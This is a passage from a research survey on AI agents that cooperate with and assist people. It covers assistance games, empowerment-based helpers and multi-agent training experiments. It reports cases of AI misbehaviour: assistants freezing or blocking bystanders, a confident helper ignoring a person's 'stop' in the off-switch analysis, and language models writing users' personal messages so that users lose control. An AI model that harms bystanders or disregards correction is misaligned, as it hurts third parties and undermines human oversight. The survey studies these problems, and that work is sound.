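| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

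People clearly liked an assistant that interrupted less, but the study can't show whether they liked that it stopped at decisions or just that its suggestions were shorter and rarer. The simulations give a little evidence on this, because assistants limited to 10 tokens got many suggestions accepted but produced fewer correct programs. The method also needs a good prediction of what the programmer will type next. It avoids inferring the programmer's overall goal by helping only with steps that are obvious without knowing that goal.

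### Some goals are likelier than others

A helper often knows something about what people want, even if it doesn't know what this person wants. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give it a list of possible value functions with a probability for each. A value function says how much total reward someone can expect from each state. When the helper finishes its own task in state s, it receives its own reward plus, leaving out discounting,

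λ × Σ P(V) × V(s)

where the sum runs over the value functions V on the list. They call λ a caring coefficient. The list can stand for several people or for several guesses about one person.

The helper can also maximise the lowest value on the list, or use a third rule that penalises it for leaving others worse off than at the start but gives no credit for leaving them better off. Suppose a helper has finished with a shared key. The next person has a 90% chance of coming in at the front door and a 10% chance of coming in at the back, 20 steps away. Each step they take to reach the key lowers the value for that person by 1.

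| Where the helper leaves the key | Steps from front | Steps from back | Average | Worst case | No credit for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the front door | 1 | 19 | **−2.8** | −19 | −7.3 |
| Where it found the key | 6 | 14 | −6.8 | −14 | **−6.8** |
| Halfway | 10 | 10 | −10 | **−10** | −10.4 |

Each rule leaves the key in a different place. The average favours the most likely visitor. The worst case protects an unlikely visitor but leaves everyone else much worse off. It also ignores how unlikely that visitor is, which is a serious weakness when utilities are hidden, because adding one very strange value function to the list can determine what the helper does. The third rule makes the helper cautious, so in this case the helper doesn't move the key.

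Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues used an experiment with two agents and one key to measure how much concern for others it takes to change an agent's behaviour. Each agent needs the key to make a box, and a selfish first agent leaves with the key.

| λ | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | First agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | Keeps the key |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | Returns the key on its way out |
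| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the other agent go first |

The first agent loses 1 by returning the key and saves the second 90, so a λ just above 1/90 is enough to make it do so. Above λ = 1, the first agent gives up 8 so that the second can gain 8, which leaves the total unchanged. A very small amount of concern prevents most of the harm in this game, as long as the agent knows that others may need the key.

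The method depends on the list of value functions. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues mention observation, simulation and asking large numbers of people as possible ways to build one, but they don't explain how to make it realistic. They also acknowledge that different agents' rewards may be on different scales, which is the problem of common units again.

### A partner who wants fewer options

People often give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues mention a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer choices about where to go on holiday. A helper that maximised the family's options could try to stop them from having the child, even though they want one.

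Franzmeyer and colleagues saw a small version of the problem. In one of their grids, the apple was at the end of a dead-end passage, where the leader has few places to go. Helpers with a short horizon and a high discount factor blocked the entrance. Helpers with a longer horizon stayed out of the way, presumably because a leader who enters the passage can also come back out. A longer horizon may not help when the leader wants to have a child, because that is hard to reverse and a helper that looks further ahead would count more of the lost options.

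Effective empowerment partly addresses this problem because it measures influence over the futures that the person's own behaviour leads to, and so ignores options they would never use. But it is also low for someone who has made up their mind, so it gives the helper little reason to support a firm decision. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest a constraint on how far the helper may go in pursuing options. A helper could also ask the person what they want, or accept correction while it works, as in the assistance games covered in the next section.

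Asking people is also difficult, because they may approve of help that leaves them with less control. *Who's in Charge?* examines real conversations with language models, including some in which the model writes a user's personal messages in full and the user appears to send them unchanged. The paper's term "disempowerment" covers more than the information measure does. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment, though fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. Some of these users may have been glad to hand over a decision and others may have regretted it later, but neither their ratings nor a count of their options would distinguish the two groups.

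### A partner who would harm others

A helper that counts only its partner's options will unlock a tool cabinet for a burglar as well as for a carpenter, because the unlocked cabinet gives both the same number of new options. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to decide whose empowerment to maximise. They also point out that changing the sign of the objective would produce a tool for taking options away from political opponents.

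The helper could count everyone's options, not just its partner's. If the burglar is likely to lock the householder out, opening the cabinet reduces the householder's options, so the helper has a reason to refuse. But to predict what the burglar will do with the tools, the helper has to work out roughly what he wants. If it assumed that people act at random, it couldn't tell the burglar from the carpenter. Some harms, such as reading someone's diary, also leave the victim's options almost untouched. So a helper that counts options may suit partners already known to be harmless, but it can't tell which partners are harmless. The same problem affects the more ambitious claim, examined in a later section, that empowering humans would be enough to align AI.

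### Someone else's options

Even a harmless partner can gain options that leave someone else worse off. In an example from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, two agents can take a short cut through a third agent's garden. When the acting agent gives the gardener a weight of 10, it accepts a penalty of 50 to build a fence, which protects the garden but makes the other agent take the long way round.

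*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measures how often helping one person disempowers someone else. A user, a bystander and an assistant share a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and bystander each walk towards a goal, and when one of them gets there, a new goal appears somewhere else. The assistant works only for the user. The bystander counts as disempowered if their total empowerment over the episode is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

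They generated 100 layouts for each of four capability levels. In each layout they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and serve it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
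| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In the first of these conditions, one assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was because moving it would never help the user. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so when it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant serving an inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove that noise. The assistant that maximises empowerment already expects the bystander to move at random, so it has less reason to freeze it.

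Widening the user's options was therefore less harmful to bystanders than serving the user's inferred goal, and much less harmful once the assistant was powerful. But the percentages include any loss, however small. An assistant that ignored the bystander would probably leave it better off than one acting at random in some layouts and worse off in others, so figures around 50% may reflect indifference. Indifference doesn't easily explain the 96%. Failing to rescue a trapped bystander also counts as a harm, because an assistant acting at random would sometimes move the box by accident.

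Yang and colleagues trained the assistant on the sum of the user's and bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly.

The user's empowerment and the bystander's can at least be added together, because empowerment is measured in bits for everybody, whereas utilities have no common unit. But equal numbers of bits may not matter equally to people. One more bit might let a trapped bystander leave a corner, or let the user choose between two routes to the same place. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight and say there is no established way to decide who should come first. Their objective also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which may be unrealistic when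 there are many.

The third rule from *Be Considerate* might disadvantage the user less, because it would penalise the assistant for reducing a bystander's options but not reward it for adding any. Without that reward, the assistant would leave the trapped bystander in the corner.

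## How can an agent learn a partner's goals while working with it?

The helpers in the last section didn't try to guess what their partner wanted, so they couldn't tell whether they were helping a burglar or a carpenter. A helper can instead start with a rough guess about its partner's goal and refine that guess as they work together, by watching, asking questions and accepting corrections.

### A game with one shared reward

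Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described this situation as a game between a person and a robot. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It consists of:

- a set of states, and a set of actions for each player;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state;
- a set of possible goals, and a reward function that depends on the goal, θ;
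- a prior, which is the probability of each starting state and goal before anyone acts;
- a discount factor γ.

Only the person knows θ, but the person and the robot both see the state and each other's actions, and both receive the person's reward. Since the robot has no reward of its own to weigh against the person's, any λ above zero would produce the same behaviour. Concern is therefore built into the assistance game, and the only remaining problem is estimating what the person wants.

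In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely, and the true value is 0.52. A person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expects people to act as if they were alone would conclude that θ is above 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, and the robot takes this as a sign of a weak preference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are then worth 0.04 less, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

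With these numbers, the person does best to make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, acting as if the robot weren't there is not the best way to teach it. They also tested this with a robot learning which parts of a grid were valuable. The robot learned more about the grid as a whole from a demonstration that passed several good spots than from an expert who headed for the best one, which taught it little except where that spot was.

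Teaching works only if the robot interprets it as intended. The best solution to the game assumes that both players know the prior over θ and could coordinate their strategies before the person learned θ, which people and machines usually can't do. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxed the assumption that the person is rational and made larger games solvable. In its solutions, the person still taught and the robot treated the person's actions as teaching.

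### Asking and deferring

The fetching example shows why uncertainty makes a helper ask. As before, fetching is worth 6p − 2 to the partner on average, where p is the probability the helper assigns to the partner wanting the object. The helper's own loss of 1 no longer counts, because the only reward is now the partner's. Asking first, and fetching only if the answer is yes, avoids unwanted deliveries and is worth 4p minus the partner's loss from being interrupted.

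| p | Fetch | Do nothing | Ask first, before the cost of asking | Highest cost at which asking pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 3.7 | 0 | 3.8 | 0.1 |

The helper asks questions without being programmed to, whenever the answer would help more than the interruption would hurt. It therefore stops asking once it is nearly sure of its partner's goals. For the same reason, it watches for a while before acting when what it would learn outweighs the delay.

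A helper's doubt about its partner's goals also affects whether it lets the partner stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) argues that assistance games naturally give a robot "corrigible incentives", or reasons to accept correction, but these depend on the robot's doubt and the person's reliability. For example, if the partner wrongly stops or allows the helper one time in five, the helper should defer when it thinks fetching is right with probability p = 0.6, because deferring is worth 1.76 and fetching regardless is worth 1.6. At p = 0.95, deferring is worth 3.02 and fetching is worth 3.7, so the helper ignores the partner. A designer could make the helper defer more often by keeping it more doubtful than the evidence warrants, but *The Off-Switch Game* shows that unnecessary uncertainty reduces the value the helper provides.

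### A goal missing from the prior

A helper can reasonably ignore its partner if its confidence about the partner's goal is justified, but a faulty prior can make the helper unjustifiably confident. If the helper initially gives a goal zero probability, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the evidence.

Suppose a kitchen robot is certain that its owner wants either tea or coffee, but she wants to be left alone. She says "stop". The robot assumes that someone who wanted a drink would say this by mistake 5% of the time, while someone who wanted to be left alone would say it 95% of the time.

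| Prior probability that she wants to be left alone | After one "stop" | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 78% | 99% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a robot assigns zero prior probability to the person wanting it to stop, it treats every "stop" as a mistake. Tea lovers and coffee lovers are equally likely to make that mistake, so the robot learns nothing from it and keeps offering drinks.

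The designer could reserve a little probability for "something not on this list". But the robot also has to predict what a person with such a goal would do, which it can't do without some idea of what the goal is.

### Houses in Minecraft

Early studies of assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game with more than 10^400. In a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks, an AI assistant helps a person build a house, but only the person can see the blueprint. Both players gain 1 point each time either of them places or removes a block correctly, and lose 1 point each time either does so incorrectly.

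An assistant that is 40% sure a block belongs somewhere expects to lose 0.2 points by placing it. Most of its guesses were wrong early in training, so an assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and adding some training on correct placement, which helped slightly. But they warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might prevent the person from building so it could do the work itself.

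AssistanceZero, their own method, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do:

1. A neural network looks at everything both players have done. It estimates which type of block belongs in each position, and predicts the person's next action.
2. The assistant simulates many sequences of actions, using the predicted actions for the person and scoring the results against the estimated house.
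3. It chooses an action that did well in the simulations.
4. During training, the program compares the network's predictions with the real blueprint and the person's real actions, and adjusts the network.

The training program therefore still reads the partner's true goal, as in the reward-sharing experiments. But here the finished assistant has learned to infer a new goal from its partner's behaviour.

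Training took far more games than people could play, so Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated person. Agents that simply built houses as efficiently as possible predicted people's actions badly, and assistants trained with them did worst. The researchers chose a model that combined planning with imitation of five people, recorded over 18 games. They then tested the assistants with this model on houses not used in training:

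| | House completed | Person's placements and removals | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Assistant trained to imitate | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built the same house repeatedly, in random order: alone, with each of these two assistants, and with an expert human player who couldn't see the blueprint either. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that when it had placed several blocks wrongly and they corrected it by breaking one or two, it removed the others.

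The ratings make the comparison with imitation look more informative than it is, because the imitation-trained assistant had only nine games with a human expert to learn from in its final stage of training. The assistants also could not ask questions, so the study tests only watching and accepting corrections. And the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's prior suited them. It might have been much less helpful to a person who wanted to build a ship.

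Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. One model would play a user with a task from a long list, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would gain nothing, because the judge would know the real task. The method would depend on the judge being hard to fool and the list covering what real users want.

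### Invented partners

Researchers can also train a helper without recordings of people by using simulated partners. In self-play, an agent practises with a copy of itself, and the two often settle on a private convention, such as always walking clockwise around a kitchen. The agent then gets in the way of anyone who walks the other way. Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, reduces this problem in two stages. The researchers first train many separate pairs and save copies of the agents from early and late in training, so that they vary in skill. They then train one agent to adapt to partners drawn at random from this pool.

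All these partners still have the same goal, a high score in the game. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, showed why this matters in Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen and earn points by serving soup. In one kitchen the tomatoes are far away, so onion soup is more efficient, and every partner in the Fictitious Co-Play pool cooked only onions. When the adaptive agent met someone who preferred tomatoes, it put onions in the tomato soup, which made the soup worthless.

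Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, invents partners with different wants:

1. List events in the game, such as picking up an onion or serving a soup, and give each a random weight. A partner's hidden reward is the weighted sum of the events that happen.
2. For each hidden reward, train one agent to maximise it alongside another that maximises the game's score.
3. Count how often each event happens with each of these biased partners. Starting from one partner, repeatedly add the one whose counts differ most from those already chosen.
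4. Combine the chosen partners with an equal number trained on the game's score, for a pool of 36.
5. Train an adaptive agent with partners drawn at random from the pool. It isn't told what its partner wants and has to work out how to play from what the partner does.

The filtering in step 3 matters because many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. If one partner picks up ten onions, a second picks up nine onions and a tomato, and a third picks up one onion and eight tomatoes, the first and third make the most varied pair. When Yu and colleagues kept all the near-duplicates, the pool was larger, but the adaptive agent did worse in two of the three kitchens where they tried this.

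They also prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward can produce it. The proof covers partners who behave oddly, but not partners who change their behaviour in response to the agent. In practice, the partners' goals are also limited to events on the researchers' list.

The method helped most with partners whose preferences were strong. These are average game scores with three scripted partners:

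| Partner | Fictitious Co-Play | Best of the three other methods | Hidden-Utility Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only puts tomatoes in pots (distant tomatoes) | 16 | 23 | 278 |
| Puts tomatoes in pots and delivers soup (distant tomatoes) | 178 | 180 | 235 |
| Keeps putting dishes on counters (ring-shaped kitchen) | 57 | 57 | 79 |

Yu and colleagues then recruited 60 volunteers and split them into five groups, each with its own kitchen. In the first stage, people played freely and ranked the agents by how much they helped. The agent trained with Hidden-Utility Self-Play came first by a clear margin. In the second stage, people aimed for the highest score they could get. In a kitchen with several kinds of order, they averaged 383 points with the new agent and at most 324 with any other. In the kitchen with distant tomatoes, only the new agent correctly added tomatoes to a pot that already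 had some. In two simpler kitchens with only onions, all the agents performed about equally well.

A pool can hold only a limited number of partners. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model that describes each partner's style of play with 16 numbers and can generate a partner from any such set. This method, GAMMA, can blend the styles in its training data into new ones. When recordings of people are available, a version called human-adaptive GAMMA generates partners whose styles are close to those of the people recorded.

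Eighty people recruited online played one-minute games in two complicated kitchens, with these average scores:

| Source of training partners | First kitchen | First kitchen, with GAMMA | Second kitchen | Second kitchen, with GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi, a pool with incompatible conventions | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| MEP, a pool with more varied behaviour | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
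| Imitations of people | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| MEP pool and recordings of people (human-adaptive) | – | 91 | – | 93 |

GAMMA more than doubled the score of Fictitious Co-Play in the first kitchen and nearly doubled it in the second. But its gain over MEP in the first kitchen wasn't statistically significant, and in the second it did slightly worse than plain imitation of people. The human-adaptive version scored highest in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues report that it beat the strongest earlier methods by 60% and 43%, but the scores in their table put its lead at about 20% and 9%, and the 9% lead isn't statistically significant. They didn't compare GAMMA with Hidden-Utility Self-Play.

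The CoMeDi results show the problem of missing goals again. No partner in that pool had discovered how to use tomatoes in the second kitchen, so GAMMA had no tomato-using partners to blend, and the agent never learned to cook with one.

### Adaptation without concern

In both methods the adaptive agent maximises the game's score, so training with all these partners does not show that it has learned to care about what they want. In Hidden-Utility Self-Play, the partner's hidden reward trains only the partner. The adaptive agent helps a tomato lover because tomato soup also earns points, and it would do so even if its λ towards that partner's hidden reward were zero.

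For example, the new agent scored 79 points with the scripted partner that keeps putting dishes on counters, so it managed to serve soup despite this partner. The score doesn't measure how well the partner met its own goal of putting dishes on counters, and training gave the agent no reason to help with that. If the agent needed a dish for a soup, it would have reason to take one of the partner's.

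The rankings from free play are better evidence that people felt helped, since nobody told them to aim for points. They still don't show that the agent gave weight to people's wishes, because an agent that adapts well to its partner to score points can also be pleasant to play with.

This would become training for concern if the adaptive agent were rewarded for raising its partner's reward. That is possible because the program that generates the partners has access to every hidden reward. The result would amount to an assistance game with many invented people. It could also teach the agent to help partners whose goals earn no points, which the existing training doesn't do.

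### Friend or foe

Yu and colleagues varied what partners want from the game, while Baker varied how much agents value one another. In each training episode, the program sorts agents into random groups and gives each agent random weights on its own reward and the rewards of others in its group. Each agent sees only a noisy version of these weights and is told how noisy it is, so it may not know whether another agent is a friend. At test time, the agents know that they have no weight on anyone else's reward.

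In Baker's Prisoner's Dilemma, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets −2. An agent in a single round should cooperate if its λ is above 1/2, so random weights produce some partners who cooperate and some who don't. An agent that can't see the weights has to judge its partner from behaviour. In the repeated game, agents trained this way cooperated with copies of themselves at test time, but defected much more against a partner that always defected. Agents trained only on their own rewards defected throughout. Reciprocity never developed when agents shared rewards equally and knew exactly who was on their side.

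Agents also learned from watching others. One agent watched a second either always cooperate or always defect with a third, then played the second for the first time. More often than not, the first agent treated the second as the second had treated the third. When Baker tested whether agents remembered a reliable partner over several rounds, the results were much less consistent.

In a survival game, three agents need food, but there is enough for only two. Selfish agents died at similar rates to one another. Baker's agents died less often overall, but in some episodes one agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths because the other two had teamed up to keep it away from the food. The training raised average welfare by producing loyalty within a coalition, which is far from general concern for others.

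### Partners with private payoffs

The experiments don't show how much an AI agent has to observe before it can serve a new partner well. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin, 2025) studies this question in a game that two players repeat for T rounds. Each player has a private type, which determines its payoffs. The AI agent sees records of other pairs from the same population, including their types, and then meets a new partner whose type it doesn't know.

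The AI agent aims to minimise "altruistic regret", the amount by which its partner's total payoff falls short of a benchmark. The benchmark is the partner's payoff in an equilibrium that no other equilibrium can improve on for one player without making the other worse off. If several equilibria qualify, the benchmark comes from the one worst for the partner. Unlike the adaptive agents in Overcooked, this agent is therefore judged directly by how well its partner does.

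Bandyopadhyay and colleagues make two assumptions about the population. Members are *consistent* if, with any partner, each does almost as well as it could have done by always playing its best single action. They are *compatible* if any two do about as well together as they would in one of these efficient equilibria.

Neither assumption is enough alone. Suppose the partner's payoff depends only on what the AI agent does. One type of partner gets 4 if the agent plays A and 2 if it plays B, and the other type gets 2 from A and 4 from B. Even a perfectly consistent partner may never reveal its type, because its own actions don't affect its payoff. The agent then has to guess, however many records it has studied, and a partner of either type gets on average 1 less per round than it would if the agent knew its type.

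Compatible partners who aren't consistent may punish a single mistake for the rest of the game. For example, they might begin with a secret handshake and refuse to cooperate with anyone who gets it wrong. With three actions available, each extra step in the handshake can double the number of records needed to learn it. A similar exponential lower bound applies when partners are both consistent and compatible, and without any records of the population no strategy can reliably succeed.

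When both assumptions hold, the agent can still avoid having to imitate a member of the population for the whole game. It imitates one for the first m rounds, then commits to a way of playing and lets the partner adapt. The following table gives the payoffs of an inexperienced surgeon operating with an AI assistant, adapted from an example by Bandyopadhyay and colleagues:

| | Partner is fast | Partner is balanced | Partner is cautious |
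|---|---|---|---|
| **AI is fast** | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **AI is balanced** | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| **AI is cautious** | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Suppose that in six of the first ten operations both were cautious, and in the other four the AI was balanced and the partner was fast. The partner's payoff averaged 5.8. The AI now chooses at random to be cautious (60% probability) or balanced (40%) and keeps to that choice. A consistent partner learns to match it and gets 7 or 6, an average of 6.6. The AI didn't need to work out the partner's payoffs, because the partner knew them and chose its own best response.

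With N actions, K records and payoffs between 0 and 1, the data contribute at most this much to the partner's average shortfall per round:

min(1, N^(2(m+1)) × m × log K / K)

Smaller terms account for partners who are only roughly consistent and compatible. The number of records required grows exponentially with m, the length of the short imitation phase. If the agent copied a member throughout, it would grow exponentially with the length of the whole game. Even with the short phase, guaranteeing a contribution below 0.05 with three actions takes about 6 million records when m = 3 and about 200 trillion when m = 10. The theorem's guarantee requires this many, but an agent might do well with far fewer.

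The benchmark is also easy to meet in social dilemmas. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the benchmark is mutual defection, so an AI agent that defects in every round has no altruistic regret if its partner defects too. The measure rewards an agent for finding good equilibria, but an agent can do that without valuing its partner's welfare for its own sake.

### Reasons to misrepresent

All these methods treat a partner's behaviour as evidence about what it wants, and a partner who knows this can change its behaviour. In an assistance game with one person, the change is helpful. Both players receive the same reward, so misleading the robot would only make it less useful to the person. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) says this gives the person "an incentive to behave informatively". The person with a slight preference for paperclips signalled this preference by making one of each.

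This changes when a helper serves several people, or weighs its partner's reward against its own. Suppose Mara and Ben share one pot. If the robot assumes they choose with equal care, it estimates her preference for tea at 2 and his for coffee at 1, so it makes tea. But if Ben took more care and picked coffee 95% of the time instead of 73%, the robot would estimate his preference at 2.9 and make coffee. Ben would lose almost nothing by taking more care, since his choices of tea were mistakes anyway. Mara would lose 2 so that he could gain 1. She could respond by never choosing coffee, but then the robot would learn very little about who cared more.

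A partner can also exaggerate how much it would gain from a helper that loses something by helping. A helper with λ = 0.5 that loses 1 by fetching an object will fetch it only if it thinks the partner gains more than 2. A partner who would gain 1.5 therefore has reason to act as though it would gain 4. The more the helper cares about the partner, the less the partner needs to exaggerate, but the easier the helper is to exploit.

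Bandyopadhyay and colleagues consider a related kind of deception, by outsiders who learn a population's handshake and pose as members. To defend against this, each agent tracks how much better it could have done and switches to a safe strategy if that gap grows too large. This protects the agent's own payoff but doesn't reveal what the impostor wants. Their guarantee for the AI agent also assumes that the new partner plays as the recorded population did. A partner who knows the agent will commit after m rounds has a reason to play those rounds differently, to steer the agent towards the commitment that suits the partner best.

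Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a possible extension in which a robot serves a group of people with competing goals. They compare it to mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules that give people reason to reveal what they want. The robot could, for instance, give Mara and Ben ten points each to spend on their choice of drink over a month. Ben could still overstate how much he wanted coffee today, but that would leave him fewer points for tomorrow. The designer would still have to decide that ten points should count the same for both of them.

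## Does cooperation learned in games carry over to new partners and new games?

The adaptive agents in the last section did well with people they had never met, but only in the kitchens where they had trained. An agent that cared about others would also help them in situations that its training games never contained. Researchers test how far cooperation carries over by changing different things:

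| Test | What changes | What success can show |
|---|---|---|
| New partners | Who the agent plays with | The agent doesn't depend on the habits of its training partners |
| New games | The options and their payoffs | The agent learned more than which moves to make |
| Tasks of another kind | Nearly everything, including what counts as helping | Training changed something general about how the agent behaves |

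With language models, researchers also need to test the model before training it on games. Its pretraining text already included a great deal about cooperation, so a model that cooperates in a new game might have done so without the game training.

### Unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot

Machine learning researchers normally test a system on data it didn't see in training. Melting Pot, a collection of games that Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies the same principle to partners. Each game comes with ready-made players, called bots, that agents don't meet in training. After training, researchers freeze the agents so that they can't learn any more and put them in games with the bots. In some tests, the trained agents are in the majority, which shows whether they keep cooperating when a few uncooperative newcomers join. Other tests place a single agent in a group of bots to see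 whether it can adapt to their customs.

In 2023, Madhushani and colleagues used these bots to test whether training with partners of mixed social value orientation prepares an agent for strangers. In each of three two-player games, they trained four agents with target angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, ranging from mildly competitive to very generous. They froze these four and trained a new, selfish "best-response" agent to play with them, rewarding it only for its own earnings. They then tested it with ten kinds of unfamiliar opponent, including bots that always cooperate, play tit-for-tat, or cooperate three times and then stop.

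The best-response agent learned different behavior in each game. In a Stag Hunt, it tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Chicken, a player does best by standing firm while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. The agent tended to give way to partners who stood firm and stand firm against those who gave way, so the more accommodating partners ended up worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it defected against everyone, because its four training partners had each cooperated or defected regardless of what it did, which gave it no reason to cooperate.

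In the scores below, the best agent in each test gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The comparison includes an agent that acts at random and agents trained directly against the test bots. The fourth game has five players and several kinds of mushroom. Some kinds reward the player who eats them, and some reward the other players.

| Game | Trained with mixed orientations | Trained with selfish partners | Selfish agents trained together |
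|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

Partners with mixed orientations gave the best result only in the Stag Hunt, by a small margin and with just three training runs. In the mushroom game, variety in skill helped more than variety in orientation. When Madhushani and colleagues added earlier, less capable versions of the partners, as in Fictitious Co-Play, the score rose from 0.619 to 0.764 with mixed orientations and from 0.612 to 0.846 with selfish partners.

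The Melting Pot score counts only the rewards of the agents under test, so the best-response agent got credit in Chicken for taking advantage of partners who gave way. A good score shows that an agent copes with strangers, but the agent may have left them worse off.

### Language models trained by playing

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models to play three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds:

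- A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The options are called A and B and the prompt never names the game, so a model can't just repeat what it has read about it.
- Split No-Comm, in which the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both players can see these values.
- Trust-and-Split, in which the players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. They send one message each, then say how many coins they want.

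If the players ask for more than ten coins in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Two greedy players who each ask for ten get five each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If both players are honest about their hands and the loser asks for nothing, the winner gets all ten coins, worth 100. The hands are random, so each player averages 50 in the long run.

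Piche and colleagues began with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each model maximises its own reward while playing against itself. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families became greedy in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they were more cooperative before training. In Split No-Comm, they learned to ask for as much as possible of every item, even items they valued less than their partner did. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

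The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on the sum of both players' rewards, which is equivalent to λ = 1. They compared it with greedy agents and with agents trained by Advantage Alignment, a method explained below. These are the average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split, over eight training runs:

| Agent | Partner | Agent's reward | Partner's reward |
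|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | Summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on summed rewards did almost perfectly with each other but, like the unconditional cooperators in Coins, were easy to exploit. A greedy agent earned nearly twice as much with one of them as with another greedy agent.

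### Selective cooperation

Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues first developed for small neural networks, trains an agent to help its partner when things have been going well for the agent, and to stop helping when they haven't. The advantage of a move is the total reward that follows it, minus the average total in other runs of the same game. Ordinary training makes a move more likely if its advantage to the agent is positive. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

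credit for a move = own advantage + βγ × partner's advantage × Σ γ^(t−k) × own advantage in round k

Here t is the current round, the sum runs over earlier rounds k, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the new term. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the noisy-choice formula.)

Suppose β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and in the second round the agent can make a generous move with an advantage of −1 to itself and +3 to its partner. If the agent's advantage in the first round was +2, the move's credit is −1 + 0.9 × 3 × (0.9 × 2), or 3.86, so training makes generosity more likely. If its first-round advantage was −2, the credit is −5.86 and training makes generosity less likely. The term therefore works like an altruism weight that depends on the game's history, with a value of 1.62 after the good round and −1.62 after the bad one. The training program needs both players' rewards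 to calculate this, but the finished agent doesn't see its partner's rewards.

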